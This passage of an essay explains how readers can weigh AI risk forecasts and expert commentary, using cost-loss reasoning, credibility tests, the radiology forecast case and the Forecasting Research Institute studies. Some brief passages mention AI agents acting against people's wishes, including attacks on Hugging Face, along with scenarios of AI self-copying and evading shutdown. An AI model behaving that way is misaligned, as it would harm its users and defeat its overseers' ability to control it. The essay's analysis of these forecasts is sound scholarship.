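A common reply is that uncertainty about the risk weakens arguments against restricting AI as well as arguments for it. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay, pointed out that people this unsure about the risk can't also be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The absence of past disasters doesn't support a low estimate either. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that an estimate based on deaths from AI so far would probably be very low, but would apply only to current AI and not to the future systems that people worry about.

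A government also can't avoid the problem by refusing to estimate the probability. If it rejects a precaution that would remove the whole risk for 1% of the cost of the harm, it is acting as if the probability were below 1%. Sometimes the disagreement about the probability doesn't affect the decision. If the precaution cost 0.1% of the harm, both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% would justify it. If it cost 1%, only the experts' figure would. If each precaution removed only a tenth of the risk, the probability would have to be above 1% to justify the cheaper one and above 10% to justify the other. The experts' figure would then justify only the cheaper precaution, and the superforecasters' figure would justify neither.

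The effect of the policy therefore matters as much as the size of the risk, and estimates of extinction risk provide little information about that effect. Another commenter on the essay observed that the risk from an asteroid is easy to define if nobody acts. But AI companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that. A forecaster's 3% estimate may include those efforts and future laws, so it can't show what one more law would achieve.

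Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. That seems too strict as a general rule, because it excludes any precaution that costs money and helps only if the danger is real, such as the bank's approval staff. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a public justification is more convincing when a policy is very expensive or hard to reverse.

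They are also right to warn against a version of Pascal's wager, in which extinction is considered so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. As L grows, C/L approaches zero, and almost any story about extinction would justify almost any precaution. But the same reasoning would justify the opposite policy for someone who thinks, as they do, that restricting AI would make extinction more likely. Both sides would still have to show whether the policy raises or lowers the risk.

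Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) want to shift attention from the worst possible outcome to how AI is embedded in society. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the investment, chips, infrastructure or politics that such AI would depend on. Many of the papers gave probabilities or dates anyway. One suggested that building on language models could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%, while another argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

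They list questions for testing such accounts. For example, does the writer infer general ability from success at games and benchmarks? What would count as proof that people had lost control? Who owns the systems, and does the writer gain from the alarm? The questions about ownership and infrastructure are particularly useful for finding conditions that a worst-case account omits.

But the evidence Bareis and colleagues present doesn't support their further conclusion that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible ones that policymakers should prioritise. A paper's argument is incomplete if it leaves out the supply of chips, but there may still be enough chips. Their search also ended in September 2024 and excluded the books and blog posts where much of the debate takes place.

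They are right that attention is limited, and a government that spends time on extinction has less for other problems. But the same facts often matter for both the worst case and everyday harm. The amount of money the bank's agent can move without approval limits both what criminals could steal through it and what it could lose by misreading an ordinary invoice.

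## Judging commentators without technical training

Economists, historians and journalists write much of the commentary on how AI will affect society, and few of them have trained a model. Most of their readers haven't either. When a commentator and an AI researcher disagree, readers have to decide whom to believe without being able to work out the answer themselves.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/2-expert problem. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

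A novice comparing two experts often can't tell whether their premises are true, but can notice when one answers every objection and the other ignores them. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater knowledge, though not a secure one, because a practised debater can imitate it.

Agreement from other experts adds evidence only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. Suppose an expert has a 70% chance of endorsing a claim if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false. One endorsement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and two independent endorsements multiply them by about 5.4. If the other experts just copy the first, the factor stays at 2.3 however many of them there are. The nearly 2,000 signatures on the economists' statement of July 2026 are therefore much weaker evidence than 2,000 separate studies would be.

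Credentials also rest on other experts' judgement, since established members of a field award them. Fame is a poor substitute for credentials. Tetlock found that the experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than their colleagues.

To show why interests matter, Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs. Studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have funded studies of drugs they expected to do well. But a novice who knew only who funded each study would still have reason to trust the two groups differently.

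Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Ordinary people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day can see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. Similarly, a reader doesn't have to understand language models to learn whether one has passed a test that a commentator said it would fail.

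### Can a novice apply these tests?

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that using the tests for judging experts properly requires the expertise that novices lack. In the dispute over climate change, industry spokespeople can answer objections as smoothly as scientists do, and each side accuses the other of being motivated by money. Sceptics dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink, and only someone who knows the field can judge how much its members should rely on one another. People who opposed COVID vaccines could point to a well-credentialed scientist who agreed with them.

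Other philosophers are more hopeful. Elizabeth Anderson thinks citizens can find an expert's credentials with a simple web search and give more weight to active researchers than to people with only a degree in the subject. Johnny Brennan suggests that people examine how they choose experts, which might help them choose better.

Levy replies that such checks mainly extend the trust people already have. Someone who trusts universities will use a professor's title to decide whom to believe on a new subject, but the title won't persuade someone who thinks universities are corrupt. Levy would rather change the information people encounter, for example by helping reliable news sources reach more of them.

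The objection is strongest for long-running disputes, because an easy test would probably have settled them already. In AI, novices can check many new results as they come out, at least about capability and revenue. A reader who noted in January what a commentator said AI couldn't do can often find out by August whether AI has done it. Such checks help very little with forecasts about the risk of extinction or the economy of 2050, where Levy's pessimism seems mostly justified.

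### Epistemic trespassing

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) discusses experts who judge questions in a field where they lack the evidence or the skills. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes, claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested such treatments and found that they didn't work as claimed.

Ballantyne thinks trespassing is common because so many questions need evidence from several fields. To explain what killed the dinosaurs, for instance, researchers need palaeontology, geology and climate science. Forecasting how many jobs AI will replace by 2035 likewise takes knowledge of machine learning, labour markets and law, so nearly everyone who tries is trespassing in at least one of those fields.

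An expert accused of trespassing might reply that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own field's evidence settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these replies rarely succeed. A physicist whose mathematical skills carry over to economics still hasn't seen the economic evidence. Experts can learn the other field or limit themselves to conditional claims. An economist may be fully competent to say what will happen to wages if AI can do most office work for a tenth of the cost, without having any idea whether AI will be able to do that.

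In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith asks who gets to decide that someone is trespassing. Ballantyne's examples of trespassers include the biologist Richard Dawkins, for his books on religion. Smith points out that Dawkins had by then spent at least a decade mainly on religion, and wonders why the subject should belong to philosophers and not to clergy or sociologists. He calls it "epistemic squatting" when a group occupies a field by certifying its own members, and accuses one school of macroeconomists of doing this for decades with models that bore little resemblance to reality.

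Smith adds that outsiders sometimes do better than experts. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued against the official guidance on masks, and the health authorities later accepted that she was right. In a study Smith quotes, researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make people more willing to wear safety gear. Each group came up with more novel ideas for the other groups than for its own.

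These examples show that a reader shouldn't ignore outsiders, but they don't show how often outsiders are right. Smith acknowledges that the pandemic also produced many cranks. Novel ideas are useful to a helmet designer, who can test them and discard the bad ones, but a forecast has to be accurate.

DiPaolo (2022) argues in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* that experts who trespass abuse their authority, because they neglect how vulnerable novices are. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think people can justifiably judge matters outside their field more often than most philosophers allow, provided they know whom to defer to and how far. Readers of a column on AI can therefore check whether the columnist says whose technical judgement the argument relies on.

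### Splitting a commentary by competence

Because most commentary on AI mixes several subjects, a reader can judge its parts separately.

1. List the main claims, and separate those about the technology from those about people, firms and governments.
2. For each claim, ask what work would make someone competent to judge it, and whether the commentator has done that work or cites someone who has.
3. Check the technical claims against sources from the past few months, noting which model they tested and when.
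4. If a technical claim turns out to be wrong, find the conclusions that depend on it. Judge the rest on their merits.

Some claims look more technical than they are. One example is the claim that AI needs enormous amounts of money and energy. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) argues that much of this need comes from companies' decisions to keep training larger models and to use them nearly everywhere. An economist may be a better judge of those decisions than an engineer.

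The economist Daron Acemoglu's writing on AI in the autumn of 2026 is a good test of the method. In an essay for Project Syndicate and a series of questions on Twitter, he suggested that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. Joshua Gans, also an economist, quotes the essay and collects the questions with his own replies in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026).

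| Acemoglu's claim | Who could judge it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents have acted against people's wishes | Security researchers and AI testers | Reports of incidents |
| They did so because training rewards measures that can't fully capture what people want | Machine-learning researchers | Experiments that change the training |
| The systems are a "brittle house of cards" that will fail more as people demand more | AI testers | Success on the same tasks over time |
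| AI leaders' interests differ from workers' | Economists and political scientists | Who gains and who loses |
| People should confine AI to safe domains | Nobody from one field alone | The harm this prevents and the benefits it blocks |
| Democratic institutions should decide AI's direction | Citizens, with expert advice | Whether the reasons are good |

Gans doesn't dispute the first claim, and mentions AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Acemoglu presents the second only as a suspicion, which is appropriate for an economist. Gans points out that AI safety researchers have long had the same worry. In Nick Bostrom's example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips pursues it with disastrous results.

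That example also shows a gap in the argument. The paperclip AI is dangerous because it is extremely capable and has the wrong goal. Evidence that training distorts an AI's goals therefore doesn't show that the AI is far from superintelligence. In Gans's view, such systems would be both "super AND distorted".

The "house of cards" claim is partly true, because an agent that makes occasional mistakes will fail more often on a longer task. But if AI systems were collapsing under heavier demands, the length of task they can manage should have stopped growing. Instead, by early March 2026 it was on course to beat Cotra's forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. A narrower version could still be right, since agents might break more rules as people give them more freedom, even while they complete more tasks. To test that, researchers would have to count the violations by successive models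 on the same tasks.

This criticism doesn't defeat Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI, because if the systems are both capable and distorted, there is more reason to confine them. Gans objects that confinement would stop people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few. He discloses that it would probably rule out his own startup. He thinks people can learn to manage AI's distortions after the fact, as they do with one another's. That reply also depends on a technical premise, because managing a fault afterwards works only if someone can notice it and stop the agent before it does too much damage.

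Acemoglu says that if AI is even half as important as people claim, voters should have a say in its direction. That argument doesn't depend on whether AI is brittle. He considers the objection that most citizens don't understand AI well enough to contribute. Citizens don't need to know how to train a model to decide whether they would accept slower growth in exchange for fewer dismissals, but they would need experts to tell them whether a particular law would bring that about.

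### Hinton and the radiologists

AI researchers can also make claims outside their expertise. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that is "already over the edge of the cliff but hasn't yet looked down". According to Inside Story, he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, but he added, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

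Gans, who was in the audience, later wrote a post separating Hinton's prediction about reading images, which was within Hinton's expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists, which also depended on hospitals, insurers and the rest of a radiologist's job.

The prediction about images partly came true, but late. Gans cites a review by Deena Mousa, who found that most radiology models look for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work. That was the situation in 2025, and newer models may have changed it. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a Stanford radiologist who says that even where AI is more reliable on average, it makes some mistakes that people wouldn't. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton later said that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis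 and had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

The advice was much worse. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cites the economist Christoph Herpfer's figure that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years. Their caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and in May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to 400. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* gives the official projection that radiology employment will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% across all occupations.

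Several of the reasons had little to do with how well AI reads scans. Gans says diagnosis takes up only about a third of radiologists' working time. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI tools have also made scans cheaper and faster to produce, which helped increase demand.

If American hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and stopped taking radiology trainees in 2016, the country would now be short of another 4,000 to 5,000 radiologists. Training takes about five or six years, so the supply of new radiologists, roughly a thousand a year, would have ended around 2022. A trainee doctor wrote in The New Republic about knowing at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

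But the failure of this forecast doesn't show that other jobs are safe. A rule about who must read a scan protects radiologists, and few other workers have such protection. Gans therefore seems too reassuring in comparing radiologists to a canary in a coal mine and saying their survival should make us more confident that AI won't displace people. Herpfer is more careful, and says most jobs are "probably going to be reasonably safe" in the medium run as long as AI doesn't become something like AGI. Ballantyne recommends this sort of conditional claim, but it offers little comfort to readers who expect such AI soon.

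### Who are the experts on consequences?

Tyler Cowen argued in a 2023 Bloomberg column, which he excerpts in Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?*, that there are different kinds of expertise about AI. He gives the example of national security specialists, who study how destructive acts spread through a society, and says he hadn't seen many of them resign to warn the public about AI. On the larger disagreement, he thinks most people rely on their prior beliefs. He himself believes that decentralised societies are fairly robust and that intellectuals too easily talk themselves into expecting doom.

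Cowen is right that knowing how to build AI differs from knowing what it will do to society. Some AI researchers agree. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says the public tends to misread rising benchmark scores as a sign that AI is about to take everyone's job. Economists can accept what AI's builders say about the technology and still disagree about its effects. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics told Mounk, in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI will probably be as big as the industrial revolution. But he expects less growth than many people in Silicon Valley do, because of delays such as the years of clinical trials that new drugs need.

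The silence of the security specialists is weaker evidence, because they may not have looked closely at AI, or may have thought it dangerous but seen no reason to resign. The column also contains technical claims. Cowen doubts that even very impressive AIs will have all the skills needed to destroy or enslave people. Security specialists and economists can't settle that without help from people who test the systems.

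The technical knowledge of people who build AI is more useful for forecasting some effects than others. It is a small part of what someone needs to forecast hospital employment, but it matters much more for forecasting whether people could switch off an AI that resisted, because that depends largely on how the system works.

Trespassing also doesn't always push forecasts in the same direction. Ferguson (2026), in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, thinks that young technologists are too optimistic about AI's benefits and that mainstream economists have tunnel vision too.

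### Who gains from the forecast?

Readers often skip these questions and ask what the speaker stands to gain. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) writes of predicted human extinction that "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Russell’s Teapot* similarly claims that AI companies' chief executives predict mass unemployment or extinction to keep investors enthralled.

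AI companies' forecasts can serve as advertising, especially when they are about jobs. A chief executive who says AI will soon replace office workers is also telling employers that the product can do the work. A warning of extinction makes less sense as advertising, because it may attract some investors but also invites regulation and could frighten customers. The worry about extinction is also older than the companies, since Bostrom described the paperclip AI years before anyone founded OpenAI or Anthropic.

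People who reassure the public may also have something to sell. Jensen Huang says people worried about radiologists confuse reading scans with the whole job, and he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips AI uses. Jeff Chang doesn't believe AI can fully replace radiologists, and he cofounded a company that sells AI tools to them. Critics of AI can earn money and attention from books, newsletters and talks, and some would lose readers if they changed their minds. Levy notes that academics also compete for grants and prestige.

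A speaker's interest in a claim should lower a reader's trust in it to the extent that the speaker would make the claim even if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years, and an independent economist predicts that it will. Suppose also that she had a 60% chance of saying so if it were true and a 20% chance if it were false. Her prediction triples the odds, which raises the reader's estimate to about 43%. Now suppose the prediction came instead from a chief executive who had a 90% chance of saying so if it were true and an 80% chance if it were false. The reader's estimate would rise only to about 22%.

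Even if the chief executive would have given the warning whether or not it was true, the reader should return to their earlier estimate of 20%, not drop to zero. Messer's observation could therefore show that the warnings are worthless as testimony, but not that extinction won't happen. Mint's *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* handles this better, accepting that AI bosses have reason to exaggerate how disruptive their products are but still arguing for preparing.

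The same calculation gives extra weight to people who speak against their own interest. If an AI company reported that its product had failed to save customers any money, readers would have good reason to believe it.

A speaker's interest in a conclusion doesn't refute their argument, because the premises are true or false no matter who states them. Goldman distinguishes between accepting a conclusion because the speaker seems to be an expert and accepting it because one can see that the premises are true and support it. Only the first requires trusting the speaker. Anyone can check Huang's argument about radiologists by finding out how they spend their time. His interest in selling chips is a reason to look for evidence he left out.

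Some forecasts come with no argument to check. Boyd (2023), in *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, gives the example of a report in which the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the world economy. The report relied on a private database and more than 100 unnamed experts. Readers have only the firm's word for the estimate, so its interest in selling advice about AI matters a good deal.

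### Warning signs

- **An outdated claim about what AI can't do.** In June 2026 an article about Acemoglu in Fortune (2026) stated that AI was "just not great for hard tasks yet". By mid-August, as Cotra's scoring showed, AI had solved that year's hardest Olympiad problem and settled more than a dozen open research questions. The claim may still hold for jobs without clear measures of success, but then the writer should say so. Old tests go out of date quickly. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated early in 2026, a year-old figure is too low by a factor of eight.
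- **No named model or date.** "I asked a chatbot and it got this wrong" could refer to a free model from two years ago. A single failure also can't show how often a system fails.
- **A jump from a test score to a social effect.** A commentator who goes straight from "AI passed the bar exam" to "law firms will stop hiring" has left out cost, regulation and the slow spread of new technology.
- **Advice stated as confidently as the prediction behind it.** Hinton knew a great deal about image recognition, but "stop training radiologists" also required knowing how many scans doctors would order.
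- **A motive in place of a reply.** If a column spends its length on who profits from a forecast and never says which premise is false, the forecast is as likely to be true as it was before.

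## Weighing record and argument together

A reader who has scored a forecaster's past predictions and checked the argument for a claim can combine the two pieces of evidence using likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The reader multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio.

Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that an insurer will close its call centres by 2029. The claim is then endorsed by a forecaster who has endorsed 60% of the past claims that came true and 20% of those that didn't. The endorsement is three times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. The reader also finds a good argument for the claim. Arguments of this kind exist twice as often for true claims as for false ones, so the odds become 6 to 9, or 40%.

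The 40% is too high if the forecaster was persuaded by the same argument. Suppose good arguments exist for 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and the forecaster endorses only claims that have one. The reader can then infer from the endorsement that a good argument exists, so finding it adds nothing and the probability stays at 25%. If the forecaster also had separate evidence, the probability is between 25% and 40%. It helps to ask what probability the forecaster gave before hearing the argument.

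### Short records

A short record is partly luck, so the reader should pull it towards the average. The share of a forecaster's measured advantage to keep after n questions is

n / (n + k)

where k is the variance of luck on one question divided by the variance of true skill between forecasters. If luck has a standard deviation of 0.2 in Brier score and skill one of 0.03, k is about 44. Someone who beat the average by 0.05 over ten questions should keep 18% of that, an advantage of only 0.009. After 200 questions they would keep 82%.

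The same share can serve as an exponent on a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 based on ten questions becomes 3^0.18, or about 1.2, and a ratio of 3 based on 200 questions becomes about 2.5. Correlated questions count for less here too.

### Weights by kind of claim

The table below weights the record and the argument because a long record may be on the wrong subject and a tidy argument may rest on guesses. Each weight is again a power to which the ratio is raised, so a weight of 1 keeps the whole ratio and a weight of 0 removes its effect. Nobody has measured these weights, which are rough judgements based on evidence about how far records carry over to other subjects and how well good reasoning predicts accuracy. The last column applies them to the ratios of 3 and 2 above.

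| Kind of claim | Example | Record | Argument | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near and often tested | A benchmark score next December | 0.8 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Near but new | Whether a first-of-its-kind AI law passes next year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 21% |
| Distant, with measurable steps | Office employment in five years | 0.3 | 0.7 | 20% |
| Distant, with none | Human extinction by 2100 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13% |

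The argument gets little weight in the first row because extending a trend works well there. In the last row, the argument and the track record both get little weight, partly because accuracy on early questions in the 2022 tournament was almost uncorrelated with views on long-run risk. The reader's estimate therefore stays close to where it started, which is a serious problem when people start with very different estimates.

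### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week exchange between 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants to find out why the two sides disagree so much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the exchange. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

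The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics also read the main arguments for AI risk and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
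|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| World economy grows by over 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI beats people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
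| Year AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small changes in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs.

Stubbornness may be normal in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had worked with their opponents. When asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, about 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

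Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the explanation that the two sides never understood each other. Each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. This shows that the participants knew the arguments, though someone can recite an argument without seeing why others find it convincing.

Another possible explanation is that they expected different things to happen soon. They often did, but no single question about the years to 2030 accounted for more than about a tenth of the disagreement. The researchers didn't ask what would follow if several surprising things happened together, so expectations about the near future could explain more of the disagreement than this suggests.

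Different expectations about the long run explain more of the disagreement. Both groups thought powerful AI was likely this century, but the sceptics expected it to take centuries longer to displace people. They pointed to the slow progress of robots, the last few tasks that AI can't do, and the difficulty of killing everyone. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, though the concerned group also thought it far more likely that AI would develop goals that lead to extinction.

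Rosenberg and colleagues also suspect a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. This fits Robert Aumann's theorem, summarised in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, that rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start from the same probabilities and know each other's estimates and rationality. The two groups did go on disagreeing, so they probably started from different probabilities or doubted each other's judgement. But the worldview explanation rests on the researchers' reading of participants' comments, and "worldview" can easily become a label for any disagreement the other explanations don't account for.

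Splitting the difference doesn't help a reader much. The average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, but averaging the odds geometrically gives 1.7%.

### Measuring a crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the best of them. For each one they estimated how likely the event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then measured how much the answer would reduce a person's uncertainty. Uncertainty about something with probability p is

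H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest at 50%. If the crux has probability c, and the estimate would move to p₁ after a yes and p₀ after a no, its value of information is

H(p) − cH(p₁) − (1 − c)H(p₀)

Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance, and gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will try to copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate rises to 28%, and if not, it falls to 15.7%. Learning the answer would remove only about 2% of her uncertainty, yet this question was about as good as the concerned group's better cruxes. Even when the researchers picked the best question for each person, the answer removed about 5% of the uncertainty for the median concerned participant and 10% for the median sceptic.

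The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, while the concerned group's was whether respected alignment researchers (who work on making AI do what people intend) would become less worried. If those researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, and the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. Learning whether US growth would average 4% until 2030, or whether the government would require testing of AI models, would not have changed the estimate of the median member of either group. They also expected progress in mathematics to change their estimates little. The median concerned estimate would be 20% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, compared with about 24% if it didn't. So even if the mathematical results of 2026 meet the study's definition,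 they shouldn't have changed these people's estimates much.

A separate measure, the value of discrimination, is how much an answer is expected to bring two people's estimates closer together. The question that scored best on it was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the outside world. A typical pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, started with estimates of 0.2% and 22.9%. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points because Yael would become much more worried, and a no would narrow it to about 19. Both thought a no more likely, so the expected gap shrinks by about one point, or 5%, with most of the agreement coming from several years in which nothing alarming happened.

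### Early indicators and conditional trees

An event can be worth watching for even if it is too unlikely to make a good crux. If AI caused two separate disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, but that sceptic gave the disasters only about a 0.25% chance. The concerned group's estimate would fall from 25% to 2% if experts it trusted agreed on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. Recording these estimates in advance makes it harder for people to explain an event away afterwards.

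In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues developed a method for finding better indicators. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each was asked to name a plausible event that would change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, then a later event that would matter if the first one happened, and so on. The answers form a tree with a probability on each branch. The researchers turned these answers into 75 questions that could be clearly resolved, and eight superforecasters said how the answer to each question would change their estimates.

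The tree questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2.5% of the time. One of the best tree questions was whether AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. It reduced the forecasters' uncertainty by 3.6% on average, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

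The comparison makes the method look a little better than it is, because people write popular questions for many reasons and rarely to predict extinction. All the scores also depend on what eight people said they would learn, and nobody can check before 2030 whether they will change their minds. The interviews took a great deal of work, but anyone can try the approach on a smaller scale. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction together with four of the best indicators.

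Readers can also put their own probabilities into someone else's tree, as *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests. But a conditional probability does not necessarily show cause and effect. A forecaster may expect more COVID deaths if a government orders people to wear masks, because governments issue such orders when many people are dying. Similarly, a higher estimate of AI risk "if regulation passes" may only reflect the forecaster's belief that something frightening would have to happen first.

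### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Indicators don't give anyone a reason to work hard on a question that nobody will settle for decades. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing accurate forecasters into two teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the best strategy is to look for it too.

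Other results are possible. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same forecast of pandemic deaths in the next century. They could all do serious research and answer 500 million, or all skip the research and answer zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the research, zero is no longer a safe answer.

In the first of two experiments, Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different reward schemes on questions that did have answers. Those scored on predicting one another's forecasts were as accurate as those scored on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy. In the second, superforecasters predicted one another's forecasts to rank 13 policies by their effect on COVID deaths, and the authors think the ranking looks good in hindsight.

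This shows that the method can make people try, at least on questions they know how to answer, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. On the risk of extinction from AI, the result would depend almost entirely on who was in the other team, since people would answer about 0.1% if they were predicting the sceptics and about 20% if they were predicting the concerned group. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the gains from such methods may be modest and limited to the next one to five years, but argue that even this could save a huge number of lives.

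### A forecast about office jobs

Suppose an economist named Nora writes in her newsletter that AI is about to hollow out office work. A version of this forecast that can be scored is that US employment in office and administrative jobs, as measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, will be at least 25% lower by December 2031 than in December 2026. Nora gives this a 60% probability.

The reader looks for a base rate before studying Nora's reasons. In a hypothetical set of records, machines had recently become able to do the main task in each of 30 groups of occupations, and employment fell by a quarter within five years in three of those groups. That gives a starting probability of 10%, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be 5% or 20%.

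Auditing the argument produces three premises, each assuming the ones before it.

| Premise | Nora | The reader |
|---|---|---|
| By 2029 AI can do most routine office tasks more cheaply than staff | 85% | 70% |
| Employers reorganise enough by 2031 to do today's work with a quarter fewer people | 80% | 50% |
| Extra demand for office work doesn't replace the lost jobs | 90% | 60% |
| All three | 61% | 21% |

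Nora isn't a technical expert, so the reader checks the first premise against recent tests of AI agents and lowers its probability, because the tasks in those tests are tidier than most office work. On the second, Nora argues that employers would save a fortune, which shows that they will want to reorganise but not that they will finish by 2031. On the third, Nora never considers that firms might order more reports and records once these are cheaper. The reader also allows a 3% chance that jobs fall this far for some other reason, which raises the estimate from 21% to about 23%.

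The odds at 23% are 2.7 times the odds at 10%. This is a distant claim with measurable steps, so the argument gets a weight of 0.7. Using that weight as an exponent gives 2.7^0.7, or about 2.

Nora's record also gives a ratio of 3, but it covers only 40 questions, mostly about benchmarks and company revenue. Pulling the record towards the average reduces the ratio to 1.7, and applying the table's weight of 0.3 for distant claims then reduces it to 1.2.

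| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 10% |
| Argument | 2.0 | 18% |
| Record | 1.2 | 21% |

Nora believes the forecast because of this argument, so the last step probably counts some evidence twice. That puts the answer between 18% and 21%, or roughly 20%. Varying the base rate from 5% to 20%, and the probability of the second premise from 30% to 70%, gives a range of about 10% to 30%.

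The second premise affects the result most, so the reader looks for an early sign of it, such as a survey at the end of 2028 showing that a quarter of large employers had cut their office teams after bringing in AI. If the reader gives that finding a 40% chance, and would move their estimate to 38% if the survey showed it and 8% if it didn't, the survey would remove about 13% of the uncertainty.

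Some decisions don't need to wait for the survey. If a retraining scheme costs a twentieth of the harm it would prevent, then by the cost-loss rule a town should start it whether the probability of that harm is 10% or 30%, since both are above 5%.
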